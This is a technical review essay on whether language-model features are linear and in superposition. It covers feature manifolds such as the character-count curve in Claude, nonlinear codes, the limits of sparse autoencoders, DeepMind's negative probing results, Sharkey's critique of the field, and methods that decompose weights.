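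There is still a case for superposition when features have several dimensions, but m must be compared with the total number of dimensions the features need, rather than the number of features. For example, 3,000 two-dimensional features need 6,000 dimensions, so they would have to overlap in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, even though there are fewer features than dimensions. Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis with many small subspaces in place of many directions. They call their features linear in the sense that each stays within a fixed low-dimensional subspace, but they dispute that this subspace always has a single dimension.

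### Counting characters along a curve

A counting task provides a stronger case for a continuous code. Many documents have a maximum line width, so a language model has to predict where each line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this with text wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

They averaged the model's activations after an early layer for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. Such a curve is a feature manifold. The count alone determines the position along it, but the curve bends through several dimensions. A linear readout predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who relied on that test alone could easily conclude that the count had a single direction.

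The model uses these six dimensions to predict line breaks. Removing them made its predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation's values in these dimensions with the average values for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. Putting all the counts on one line would use only one, but the largest count would need an activation many times longer than the smallest to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. Transformers also rescale their activations, which removes much of the information carried by length. A curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while using activations of similar length.

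They illustrate the compromise with 150 vectors arranged in a loop, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. The best approximation of this pattern in five dimensions is a rippled curve. As two points on the curve get further apart, their dot product becomes negative, then positive again, and so on. The dot products between Claude's activations for different counts show similar ripples.

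The extra dimensions also allow a computation that would be impossible in one dimension. To detect the end of a line of text, the model compares the current character count with the line width, which it represents on a second curve. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product between the two is then largest when only a few characters remain. If each quantity were a single number, a linear map could only stretch or shift them, and their product would keep growing instead of peaking at the right place. The shape of this curve therefore matters for the computation, unlike the shape of the circle of months in Llama.

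### How dictionaries cut up a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve through ten latents that followed the character count, in a 10-million-latent dictionary from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges became wider at higher counts. At most counts, two were active. Adding the latents' directions in proportion to their activity reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks at the ten directions. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar latents in open models, and that automatically written labels often don't describe what these latents do in counting.

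The same object can therefore be described well either as one quantity on a curve or as ten sparse features whose directions overlap because they share six dimensions. Superposition appears only in the second description, where the ripples are interference. Gurnee and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent here, but find that the list of latents splits a simple mechanism into many small parts and interactions, which they call a complexity tax.

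Autoencoders do not always divide curves so neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two good outcomes. Either a small fixed group of latents spans the whole subspace the curve lies in and is active everywhere on the curve, or each latent covers one stretch of it, which is called tiling. They tested this on artificial 128-dimensional activations that combined known shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Small groups of latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at once. With fewer active, the autoencoder broke the shapes into unrelated pieces, and with more, it spread them over many redundant latents.

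Autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B resembled the last case. Bhalla and colleagues trained five autoencoder designs and looked at quantities such as temperature, colour and year. For each quantity, they added latents one at a time, picking those that best reconstructed its shape. Reconstruction kept improving even when they had used many more latents than the shape has dimensions, so no compact group of latents accounted for the shape. When the quantity was the year, most autoencoders had some latents that tracked the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

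This makes curves hard to find from a dictionary. Latents that cover different stretches of a curve may have quite different directions, and those that span its subspace may be nearly perpendicular. Similarity between directions failed to show which latents belonged together for temperature, colours and days, while statistics on which latents are active together or exclude one another did much better. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. They searched by similarity of direction, which may be part of the reason.

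Bhalla and colleagues also argue that curves could explain why autoencoders trained from different random starts learn different latents. A curve can be divided into pieces in many equally good ways, so two dictionaries may represent the same curve with entirely different latents. If so, keeping only the latents that recur between runs would discard correct descriptions of the curve along with accidents of a particular run. Bhalla and colleagues do not measure how much of the difference between runs this explains.

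Researchers also give competing explanations of where the curves come from. Gurnee and colleagues start from the fact that the model has to distinguish many values in few dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues cite work by Karkada and others that derives the curves from regularities in language, and the correlations that Prieto and colleagues studied fit this second explanation. A curve that comes from the statistics of text could appear even if the model never computes with it, so each curve needs its own causal test. Bhalla and colleagues report that the model's outputs change smoothly as they move an activation between values, including from Wednesday to Thursday. But smooth changes can mislead, since Gupta and colleagues saw them for weekdays when they moved the activation at a layer near the output, but saw steps when they did so at an early layer.

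### Codes that are not sums of features

When features lie on circles or curves, the activation is still a sum of separate contributions, but each contribution is no longer a multiple of one fixed direction. A nonlinear code is a more radical alternative because its parts cannot be separated by adding and subtracting fixed vectors.

A simple nonlinear code packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one. It rounds the first to one decimal place and appends the digits of the second, so 0.3 and 0.72 become 0.372. One dimension holds both values, whether or not the features are sparse. To recover them, a network has to isolate the first digit, subtract it and multiply the remainder by ten.

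Elhage and colleagues accept that networks could use such codes if several layers were available to retrieve the information, but they expect the codes to be inefficient. In the example, rounding to one digit requires a staircase with nine steps, and each step takes two ReLU neurons, so unpacking a single pair takes about 18 neurons. The code is also sensitive to interference. If interference adds 0.07 to the stored number, 0.372 becomes 0.442, and the readings change from 0.3 and 0.72 to 0.4 and 0.42. In an ordinary linear code, the same interference would change each reading by only 0.07. Such codes are therefore poorly suited to a network whose layers already contain a lot of interference, but this does not rule them out. Elhage and colleagues left the question open in 2022 and suggested training autoencoders with several layers on each side of a very narrow one to see what code they learn.

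A sparse autoencoder fitted to the packed numbers would need only one latent, with values such as 0.372, to reconstruct them perfectly. That latent would appear to represent the first quantity, because the second never changes the latent's value by more than 0.1. The second quantity would be missing from the dictionary, and its absence could not be detected from the loss.

The clearest learned example of a nonlinear code comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single activation vector as their memory. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained these networks to memorise and repeat sequences. The smallest, with 48 or 64 hidden units, represented the token at each position by the size of its contribution rather than its direction. Larger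 networks, with 128 to 1,024 units, kept each position in its own linear subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, though they were also compatible with the size-based code.

A simplified version shows how size can stand for position. Suppose that each kind of token has one direction, and that the first token in a sequence contributes a vector of length 1, the second a tenth of that, and the third a hundredth. The sequence B, A, C is then stored as

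h = w_B + 0.1w_A + 0.01w_C.

A network can read the largest part, subtract it, enlarge what remains and repeat. Csordás and colleagues compare these parts to the layers of an onion, because any direction cuts across several layers and no linear subspace isolates a single position. An autoencoder fitted to this code might well find w_A, w_B and w_C. Its latents would show which tokens occurred, but the latents' values would encode their order, and an L1 penalty strong enough to suppress values of 0.01 would erase the third token.

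This is a counterexample to the strong claim that networks represent everything in separate linear subspaces, but its relevance to language models is less clear. The networks learned this representation on a task that requires storing an exact sequence in one small memory. They seem to have learned it because they lacked room, since wider networks learned linear solutions. A transformer can use attention to look back at earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one activation.

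A different objection comes from coding theory, which judges a code by how much information it carries and how well it resists noise, not by what any single neuron means. Marshall and Kirchner proposed an account of polysemantic neurons along these lines in 2024. Elhage and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. A code can represent sixteen pictures, each with one of four shapes in one of four colours, using sixteen neurons, one for each picture, or eight, one for each shape and each colour. But four neurons that are either on or off also have sixteen different patterns, which is enough to identify every picture. Every neuron in that code can be polysemantic simply because the code uses every available pattern.

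A sparse autoencoder would give a misleadingly tidy account of the four neurons. It would learn fifteen latents, one for each pattern with at least one neuron on, and each would be active for a single picture. A single ReLU latent can detect any one of these patterns, and the L1 penalty favours this solution. For the pattern with all four neurons on, the penalty is 4 if the dictionary has one direction per neuron, but only 2 if it has a direction for the pattern. Fifteen latents in four dimensions is strong superposition in one sense, because the pictures outnumber the neurons and never occur together. But if the patterns were assigned at random, "red" might have no direction. A network that used the colour would have to compute it from the pattern, and the dictionary would not contain it.

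Circles and curves are well documented in language models. The evidence for codes that use size or packing comes from small networks and constructions, and it does not show that language models use such codes on a large scale.

### The part that autoencoders fail to rebuild

An autoencoder would leave part of the activations unexplained even if every activation were exactly a sparse sum of feature directions, so an unexplained remainder is not in itself evidence of nonlinear codes. If language models do use such codes, though, signs of them might appear in that remainder. The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues analysed explained at least 85 per cent of the variance, which leaves up to 15 per cent unexplained. Shi and colleagues call such remainders dark matter, a name that may suggest a new kind of structure.

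One reason is the L1 penalty, which makes active latents too small. For perpendicular directions, the loss (f − z)² + λz is smallest when z = f − λ/2, so a feature with value 1 is reconstructed as 0.9 when λ is 0.2. Interference adds errors because the encoder is only a linear map followed by a ReLU. An autoencoder also leaves out features that are too rare to be worth a latent.

Continuous features cause another kind of error. Dalili and Mahdavi trained autoencoders on artificial activations with known subspaces. When they halved the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the number of latents mainly responsible for representing a 16-dimensional feature rose from 32 to 647, and reconstruction got worse. The number for a four-dimensional feature stayed near 8. The activations were still sums of features, but the assumption that each feature has a single direction caused the error.

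A wider dictionary reduces the errors due to rare features, but it also divides curves into finer pieces, so an improvement with width does not reveal whether the error came from rare features or from curves. Even zero error would not rule out a nonlinear code, as the packed numbers show. Reconstruction error measures how well the autoencoder fits. To learn more from it, researchers would have to show that a specific alternative reconstructs the missing part and predicts its effect on the model's output.

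### Dictionaries of subspaces

The most direct way to handle features with several dimensions is to put them in the dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi divide the latents into groups, each with its own small subspace. For each activation, the autoencoder computes all the latents, keeps the few groups with the greatest overall activity and sets the rest to zero. The loss has no sparsity penalty on latents within an active group, so it doesn't favor splitting a circle into pieces. A separate term in the loss discourages each group from using more dimensions than it needs. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution for a single feature uses one group, which spans exactly the feature's subspace, but they have no such proof for several features at once.

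They used GPT-2 to compare an autoencoder that has 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active at a time, against ordinary autoencoders of the same total size. For each measure, the table shows the grouped autoencoder's result next to the best result from three ordinary designs.

| Measure | Groups | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept when reconstructions replace activations | 98.7% | 99.7% |
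| Absorption in families such as weekdays or countries (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family from six latents | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The third row is the most convincing. A single group is a better guide to which weekday or country a text mentions than the six best separate latents are. The absorption comparison is less fair, because it scores a whole group at once but ordinary latents one at a time. In Mistral 7B, one group contained all twelve months in a complete ring, while an ordinary autoencoder had 77 latents that responded strongly to month names. In prompts that called for a month name, removing the group's subspace from an activation lowered the probability of one from 86 to 41 per cent.

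The groups also have drawbacks. Their reconstructions preserve slightly less of the model's performance, so this comparison gives no evidence that the missing part of activations consists mainly of features with several dimensions. Researchers must also choose the size of the groups as well as their number. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the size from six to two, absorption in families rose from 24 to 43 per cent. A group that is too large can combine different features, and one group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons. A group also does not show whether its contents form a continuous ring or seven separate points.

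Dictionaries of subspaces still assume that an activation is a sum of a few contributions from a much larger collection. The GPT-2 dictionary has 24,576 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Such dictionaries would fail on the onion code much as an ordinary autoencoder does.

### Redescribing a nonlinear code

Defenders of linear representations can also reply that linearity depends on what one counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues mentioned in 2022 that a nonlinear code can become linear "with more exotic features". The ten overlapping ranges for the character count are a harmless example. For the packed numbers, the exotic feature is the packed number itself, which certainly has a direction. For the four neurons, it is the identity of each picture.

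Unless there is a limit on what counts as a feature, this reply works for any network. Every possible input could be treated as a feature that is active only on that input, with the activation it produces as its direction. Each activation would then be a sum with a single term, the features would outnumber the dimensions, and only one would be active at a time. The first three assumptions behind sparse autoencoders would therefore be true of a random network, and even of a table of random numbers. If nothing could contradict these assumptions, they would give no reason to expect a dictionary to be informative.

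The hypothesis becomes testable again if researchers name the features before they look at the activations. It then predicts that changing one feature moves the activation by the same vector whatever the other features are. Gupta and colleagues provide a good test for weekdays, although they had a different purpose. They took nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the other six. The surrounding text moved all seven activations together and mostly preserved their arrangement. Subtracting each excerpt's average of the seven reduced the scatter of each day's activations from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The activation is therefore nearly the sum of one term for the weekday and one for its context, as the hypothesis predicts, with a smaller remainder that depends on both.

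The hypothesis also implies that a larger value along a direction should mean more of the same property, or greater confidence in it. Weekdays pass this test too, at least roughly, because activations move towards the centre as the text makes the day less certain. The onion code fails because reducing a token's contribution to a tenth moves the token to a later position instead of making it less present. The packed number also fails, because a small increase changes the second quantity until it reaches its limit, and then changes the first. Inventing a feature that makes the formula true would not remove these failures.

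When both descriptions pass, as they do for the character count, the choice depends on which is shorter and easier to use. One curve and a rotation explain how Claude compares the count with the line width more simply than a list of latents and all their connections. Gurnee and colleagues still used the list to find the curve, after making little progress with readouts trained for quantities they had chosen themselves.

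## Whether sparse dictionaries need superposition

Researchers usually argue for superposition and sparse autoencoders together, but superposition could occur without sparse autoencoders working, and vice versa. A sparse dictionary might make a layer easier to interpret even if the layer had fewer features than dimensions, and it might fail on a layer with millions of features in superposition.

### Uses that survive without superposition

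If neurons are polysemantic only because a layer's feature directions, though perpendicular to each other, don't line up with the neurons, a researcher has to find the rotation that aligns them. Principal component analysis can't find it if the features are independent and vary equally, because the variance is then the same in every direction.

A sparsity penalty can find feature directions that don't align with neurons. Take two features that are each 0 or 1 and whose directions lie at 45 degrees to two neurons. When one feature is active, the feature values sum to 1 and the absolute values of the neurons' outputs sum to √2. When both are active, the feature values sum to 2 and the neurons' total is still √2. The L1 penalty therefore favours the true directions over the neurons unless the features are often active together. If the features are independent and each is active with probability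 p, the penalty favours the true directions whenever p is below about 0.59.

This argument supports sparsity but not an overcomplete dictionary, since m latents would be enough. It applies mainly to the residual stream, where nothing forces features to align with coordinates. Independent component analysis competes directly with sparse dictionaries here because it can also recover independent, sparse features when there are at most m of them. Learned dictionaries scored higher in the early comparison that scored short descriptions, but such scores do not establish which method found the right directions.

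Sparse dictionaries can also be used to cluster activations. An autoencoder that allows only one active latent assigns each activation to the closest dictionary direction, and there can be more clusters than dimensions whatever the layer represents. A wide autoencoder can give each combination of a few properties its own latent, much as in the example of four neurons and sixteen pictures. A list of these combinations might be useful to someone who wants to know what kinds of text the layer distinguishes, even if the network has only a few features.

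Several researchers defended sparse autoencoders in these terms in 2025, in a discussion of negative results from Google DeepMind. One commenter called them a neat way to partly understand activations, closer to clustering than to a method for finding a model's true directions. Marks agreed, saying he had always treated them as fancy clustering with a loose link to the model's mechanisms. He also argued that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. On this view, absorption is still a fault, because a cluster labelled "animal" that leaves out dogs will mislead its users, but feature splitting is not, because coarse and fine clusterings can both be informative.

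The remaining use is generating hypotheses about data and models. The DeepMind report by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describes one success. While training classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, they found from the latents that the two sets also differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A classifier could have learned to detect the formatting instead of the harm, so they removed the differences. They add that, given more time, they could plausibly have found the problem without an autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), simple baselines gave similar results to autoencoders at finding such accidental correlations and poor data.

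Marks defends a more specific use. He and others experimented on a classifier trained to identify people's professions from short biographies, which also relied on gender. They removed the latents related to gender without labelled examples that separated gender from profession. He considers this more impressive than discovering the correlation, because few other methods work without such examples. However, deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems.

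None of these uses requires features to outnumber dimensions. A sparse dictionary is worth using for them only if it outperforms methods that need less compute, and there is little evidence that it does.

### How dictionaries can fail if superposition is real

The table lists the five assumptions behind sparse autoencoders, what would make each one false, and whether a sparse dictionary would still be worth fitting in that case.

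| Assumption | What would make it false | Case for an overcomplete dictionary | Case for any sparse dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Activations are sums of feature directions | Features that fill planes or follow curves | Remains if the features together need more than m dimensions, but subspaces suit them better than directions | Remains |
| | Nonlinear codes | Only as clustering | Only as clustering |
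| 2. Features outnumber dimensions | A rotated perpendicular code, or a network that ignores the features it has no room for | Only as clustering | Remains, as a way to find the rotation |
| 3. Few features are active at once | Properties that are active on most inputs | Falls for those properties | Falls for those properties |
| 4. A sparse fit finds the true directions | Absorption, or many dictionaries that fit equally well | Latents are only rough guides | Latents are only rough guides |
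| 5. The network uses those directions | Properties that are readable but play no part in later layers | Remains as a description of activations, not of computation | The same |

Only the assumption in the second row concerns superposition, and a sparse dictionary loses relatively little if it is false. Sparsity matters more because both the network and the researcher rely on it.

Superposition also makes the fourth assumption less secure, because knowing the right directions is no longer enough to determine the feature values. So although superposition is the main reason for using an overcomplete dictionary, it is also a reason to doubt that the dictionary's latents are correct.

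Shi and colleagues add that the dictionary must cover the right part of the network, since one fitted to a single layer can miss a feature that develops over several. The training text also matters. In a task of completing sentences about Mary and John, they report that autoencoders trained only on such sentences came close to a dictionary built from known properties, while those trained on general text did worse on every test. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the general ones had received less tuning. But both kinds were trained on the same model, so the quality of the dictionary depended on how the researchers fitted it, whatever superposition the model contained.

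### DeepMind's negative results

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help with a task that is useful in itself, detecting harmful requests in a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. If latents correspond to the concepts the model uses, a classifier that relies on only a few latents should ignore accidental features of the training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

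They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources. The test set included new jailbreaks, which are text added to a prompt to get around a model's refusals, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of the words in a dangerous prompt.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training examples. Classifiers with about 20 latents fitted the training examples well but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly reports that probes on latents did not consistently beat baselines in other difficult conditions.

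Smith and colleagues leave the cause open. Perhaps the model has no single feature for harmful intent and the probe adds up many related ones, in which case the autoencoder may have worked as intended. Or perhaps the model has such a feature that the autoencoder failed to learn. They also mention general faults, such as absorption and weak latent activity with no clear meaning, and say it is unclear whether models contain a set of "true concepts" at all.

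These explanations do not depend on whether features outnumber dimensions, and the result is weak evidence either way. A linear readout trained for one property can work well in a layer with or without superposition.

Marks objected that the experiment was a poor test even of autoencoders. He thinks classifiers restricted to a few latents might generalise no better than ordinary probes even if the latents were perfect, because it is a separate hypothesis that fewer concepts generalise better. This objection is fair for the sparse classifiers, but it doesn't apply to another of the results. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, with no limit on the number of latents. These probes did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Every reconstruction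 loses some information, but this loss was large enough to matter for a task that people care about.

Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the researchers' definition. A probe learns that definition from labelled examples, but an autoencoder is trained without those labels. Predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test of whether latents match the concepts the model uses.

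The DeepMind team gave research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this experiment. Other groups had also found negative results in probing, in removing knowledge from models and in steering their behaviour, and most successes with clear baselines seemed narrow. The team suggested that the field had overinvested in sparse autoencoders, but still expected them to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour and poor data.

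### Sharkey's second wave

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, places such disappointments in a longer history. He uses Thomas Kuhn's model of science, in which researchers share a framework, or paradigm, until anomalies build up and cause a crisis, after which a new paradigm may take over. Sharkey thinks that mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of neural networks as models of the mind. He describes smaller "waves" within mechanistic interpretability that follow the same pattern.

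In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers set out to show that networks contain interpretable structure at all. Polysemantic neurons caused that wave's crisis. The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, which led researchers to look for a practical remedy, and they soon settled on sparse dictionaries. Sharkey thinks the second wave is now in crisis too, and that the DeepMind results were the final trigger.

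*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* lists seven anomalies:

- nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature;
- there is no general way to identify multi-dimensional features or their boundaries;
- the theory does not explain why features have the geometry they do;
- small dictionaries miss features, while latents in large ones can be broken down further;
- latents show splitting and absorption;
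- it is unclear what it means for a representation to extend over several layers or attention heads;
- attempts to use latents for practical tasks have had mixed results.

The list includes no evidence that features are fewer than dimensions. Most of the items concern the format of features or the quality of the fit, which are the first and fourth assumptions. The missing definition does bear on superposition, because the claim that features outnumber dimensions is unclear until someone defines what to count. Sharkey was developing a rival method when he wrote this, so he had a stake in the idea of a crisis. But researchers who work on sparse autoencoders had documented most of these problems themselves.

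In a reply to the post, Adam Shai agreed with much of it but thought Sharkey had judged neuroscience too generously, because the inherited framework may be wrong. As weak evidence, he cited how little researchers have learned with it about language models, which are far easier to experiment on than brains. Sharkey answered that slow progress in neuroscience does not show how far away the right ideas are, and that a framework close to the present one is just as likely to succeed. Shai also asked whether having a poor paradigm is any different in practice from having none, and Sharkey was not sure that it is. Another commenter complained that the history leaves out earlier research on explaining machine-learning models, in which many of the same difficulties had already come up.

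### Which assumptions researchers have protected

Kuhn's model describes when a framework comes under strain, but not which parts of it researchers give up first. The philosopher Imre Lakatos divided a research programme into a hard core, which its members refuse to abandon, and a protective belt of other assumptions, which they revise when predictions fail. He did not consider this irrational. He called a programme progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions that turn out to be correct, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Sharkey does not distinguish between core and belt in his post, so applying the distinction to the five assumptions is an interpretation.

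The fourth assumption, that a sparse fit finds the true directions, looks most like part of the belt. When the L1 penalty made latents too small, researchers changed the penalty. When absorption became a problem, they tried new designs such as Matryoshka autoencoders, which use nested dictionaries. Smith and colleagues describe the Matryoshka design as a fairly small change that seems to have reduced absorption substantially. They also admit that it is hard to tell which faults are fixable and which are fundamental. This uncertainty lets researchers keep repairing a method for a long time.

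Many researchers now keep only part of the first assumption. They still treat an activation as a sum of a few separate contributions, but they no longer assume that every feature has a single direction. This revision was at least partly progressive, since a single group of latents identified weekdays and countries better than the best individual latents did. The third assumption has changed least, because new designs control sparsity differently but all still require it. The fifth was never protected in the same way, because researchers routinely test it by intervening on latents.

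It is harder to say whether the second assumption, superposition itself, belongs to the core. It seems to, because it has survived the disappointing results almost untouched. One harmless reason is that most of those results do not bear on it. Researchers have also tested it directly when they could, and Bhagat and colleagues rejected a well-known example of computation in superposition after finding another explanation. Those who use autoencoders for clustering no longer need the assumption. Shi and colleagues report that Sharkey and others raised the same choice in a 2025 review, asking whether the assumptions of sparse dictionary learning are fundamentally valid or merely useful in practice.

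Researchers who count the successes of sparse autoencoders as evidence for superposition should also count their failures as evidence against it. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident in superposition, and thinks that autoencoders would succeed with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. A success should raise their confidence to about 86 per cent, and a failure should lower it to about 73 per cent. If they think a failure would be no evidence at all, because so many other things can go wrong, they have to accept that a success would be no evidence either. The numbers are illustrative, but the point matters because the success of sparse autoencoders is often said to be the main support for superposition in language models.

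### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Sharkey's candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition, which looks for the parts of a network in its weights. It keeps the idea of superposition but replaces features with mechanisms as the basic units. A mechanism is a part of the weights that does one job, and a feature is whatever property of the input activates a mechanism. In principle, a mechanism can read from several dimensions at once or extend over several layers, which would deal with two of Sharkey's anomalies.

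*Interpretability in Parameter Space* described the first version, which split a network into components that each covered all its weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains how later methods differ. One uses smaller components and trains a separate function to estimate which of them each input needs. Another reconstructs gradients instead of weights. Gradients describe how the output responds to small changes in the weights.

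The largest test so far of the version with smaller components is by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is a remainder that training tries to keep small. Each component c reads the activation along the direction v_c and writes the result along u_c. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can describe mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

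Every matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this form, and the method chooses among them by removing components. For each token, a second network gives every component an importance g between 0 and 1. The model's output should stay nearly the same if each component is multiplied by any number between its g and 1. Training keeps the importances low and tests the output with both random multipliers and multipliers that an adversary chooses to do the most damage.

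This requirement discourages feature splitting. Suppose that one mechanism detects "the", and a decomposition replaces it with ten copies, one for each of ten contexts, so that only one copy counts as important at a time. If each copy is full size, switching on the nine unneeded copies as well makes the output ten times its correct size. If each is a tenth of the size, all ten are needed every time, so splitting has no benefit. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore predicted that extra capacity would go unused. The nearly constant number of components in their experiments confirmed this, which makes the result progressive in Lakatos's terms.

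The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model used about 10,000 components, of which an average of 205 were important for each token. The loss rose from 2.71 in the original model to 2.84 with random multipliers and to 2.94 when only components of non-zero importance remained. The original model had reached these losses after 27 and 12 per cent of its training respectively, so the short descriptions leave out a good deal of what it learned later.

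Bushnaq and colleagues also found that the components balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders when each method used its usual training objective. The components no longer had a clear advantage when both methods used the same objective, although the transcoders depended more on being tested under the objective used to train them. The components revealed computations that several attention heads share. For example, removing one component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in more than one head.

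We can't tell from the number of components whether this model uses superposition. In the second layer, the four attention matrices have 386 active components between them and the two MLP matrices have 462. Each matrix could have up to 768 perpendicular components, so no matrix in that layer has more components than dimensions. But one component can combine several mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network that has 64 circuits in layers of width 21, where eight components could perform the computations of all 64. After seeing signs that some components took part in two unrelated computations, they added a penalty on frequently used components to separate such mixtures.

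A commenter on Sharkey's post had already raised a related problem. If two unrelated mechanisms both need the full value of the same weight, they cannot be separate parts of a sum, and with enough sharing the decomposition might collapse into a single component. Another commenter questioned the claim that nothing can be missing because the components add up to the original weights, arguing that a large component nobody can explain would be much the same as a missing one.

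The most serious limitation is that some combinations of supposedly unimportant components change the model's output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues had an adversary search for damaging multipliers and measured how far these moved the model's predictions from the originals, using a divergence that is zero when the two agree. The divergence was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to search, but 40 when it had 320. Nobody knows how much robustness is enough, though complete robustness may be the wrong goal if the network uses superposition, because every unused mechanism can contribute a little interference and an adversary can make these contributions add up.

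Practical results are also modest. Bushnaq and colleagues made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face by changing the write direction of one component. They acknowledge that they chose a favourable case, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. They rarely grouped components into larger mechanisms, so the experiment did little to test whether the method solves the problem of multi-dimensional features.

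Shai's main objection was that Sharkey's new approach resembles the second wave with weights in place of activations. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's description of the approach, and most of it still made sense. He also noted that researchers who study activations already use interventions to check that their features affect the network's behavior. Sharkey replied that he had not claimed to have a new paradigm, and that a method designed to solve the second wave's problems should be expected to resemble it in some ways.

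*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) gives Shai's objection more substance. In its method, a sparse encoder like an autoencoder's selects which weight components are active for each token. The same latents must reconstruct the residual stream, while the components must reproduce the weight matrix's output. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of this method, so there is no sharp boundary between decomposing activations and decomposing weights.

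The test covered one matrix in each of three models. A language model had to pick out which of five texts did not belong with a component, so guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The method of Bushnaq and colleagues was at or near chance on the two larger models. Removing its components from Qwen was also no better than removing random ones at changing a chosen feature without disturbing others, while removing the new method's components was 6.7 times better than random. These results come from a competing group and cover single matrices instead of whole models. The scores in the table also depend only on when a component is active. Korznikov and colleagues showed that even an autoencoder with a random encoder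 can have many latents that do well on such tests.

Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unneeded components can be removed in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. But that requirement was the main reason to expect that decomposing weights would avoid feature splitting. Their method works on larger models by relying on sparse activation features, so it also makes the assumptions that parameter decomposition was meant to avoid.
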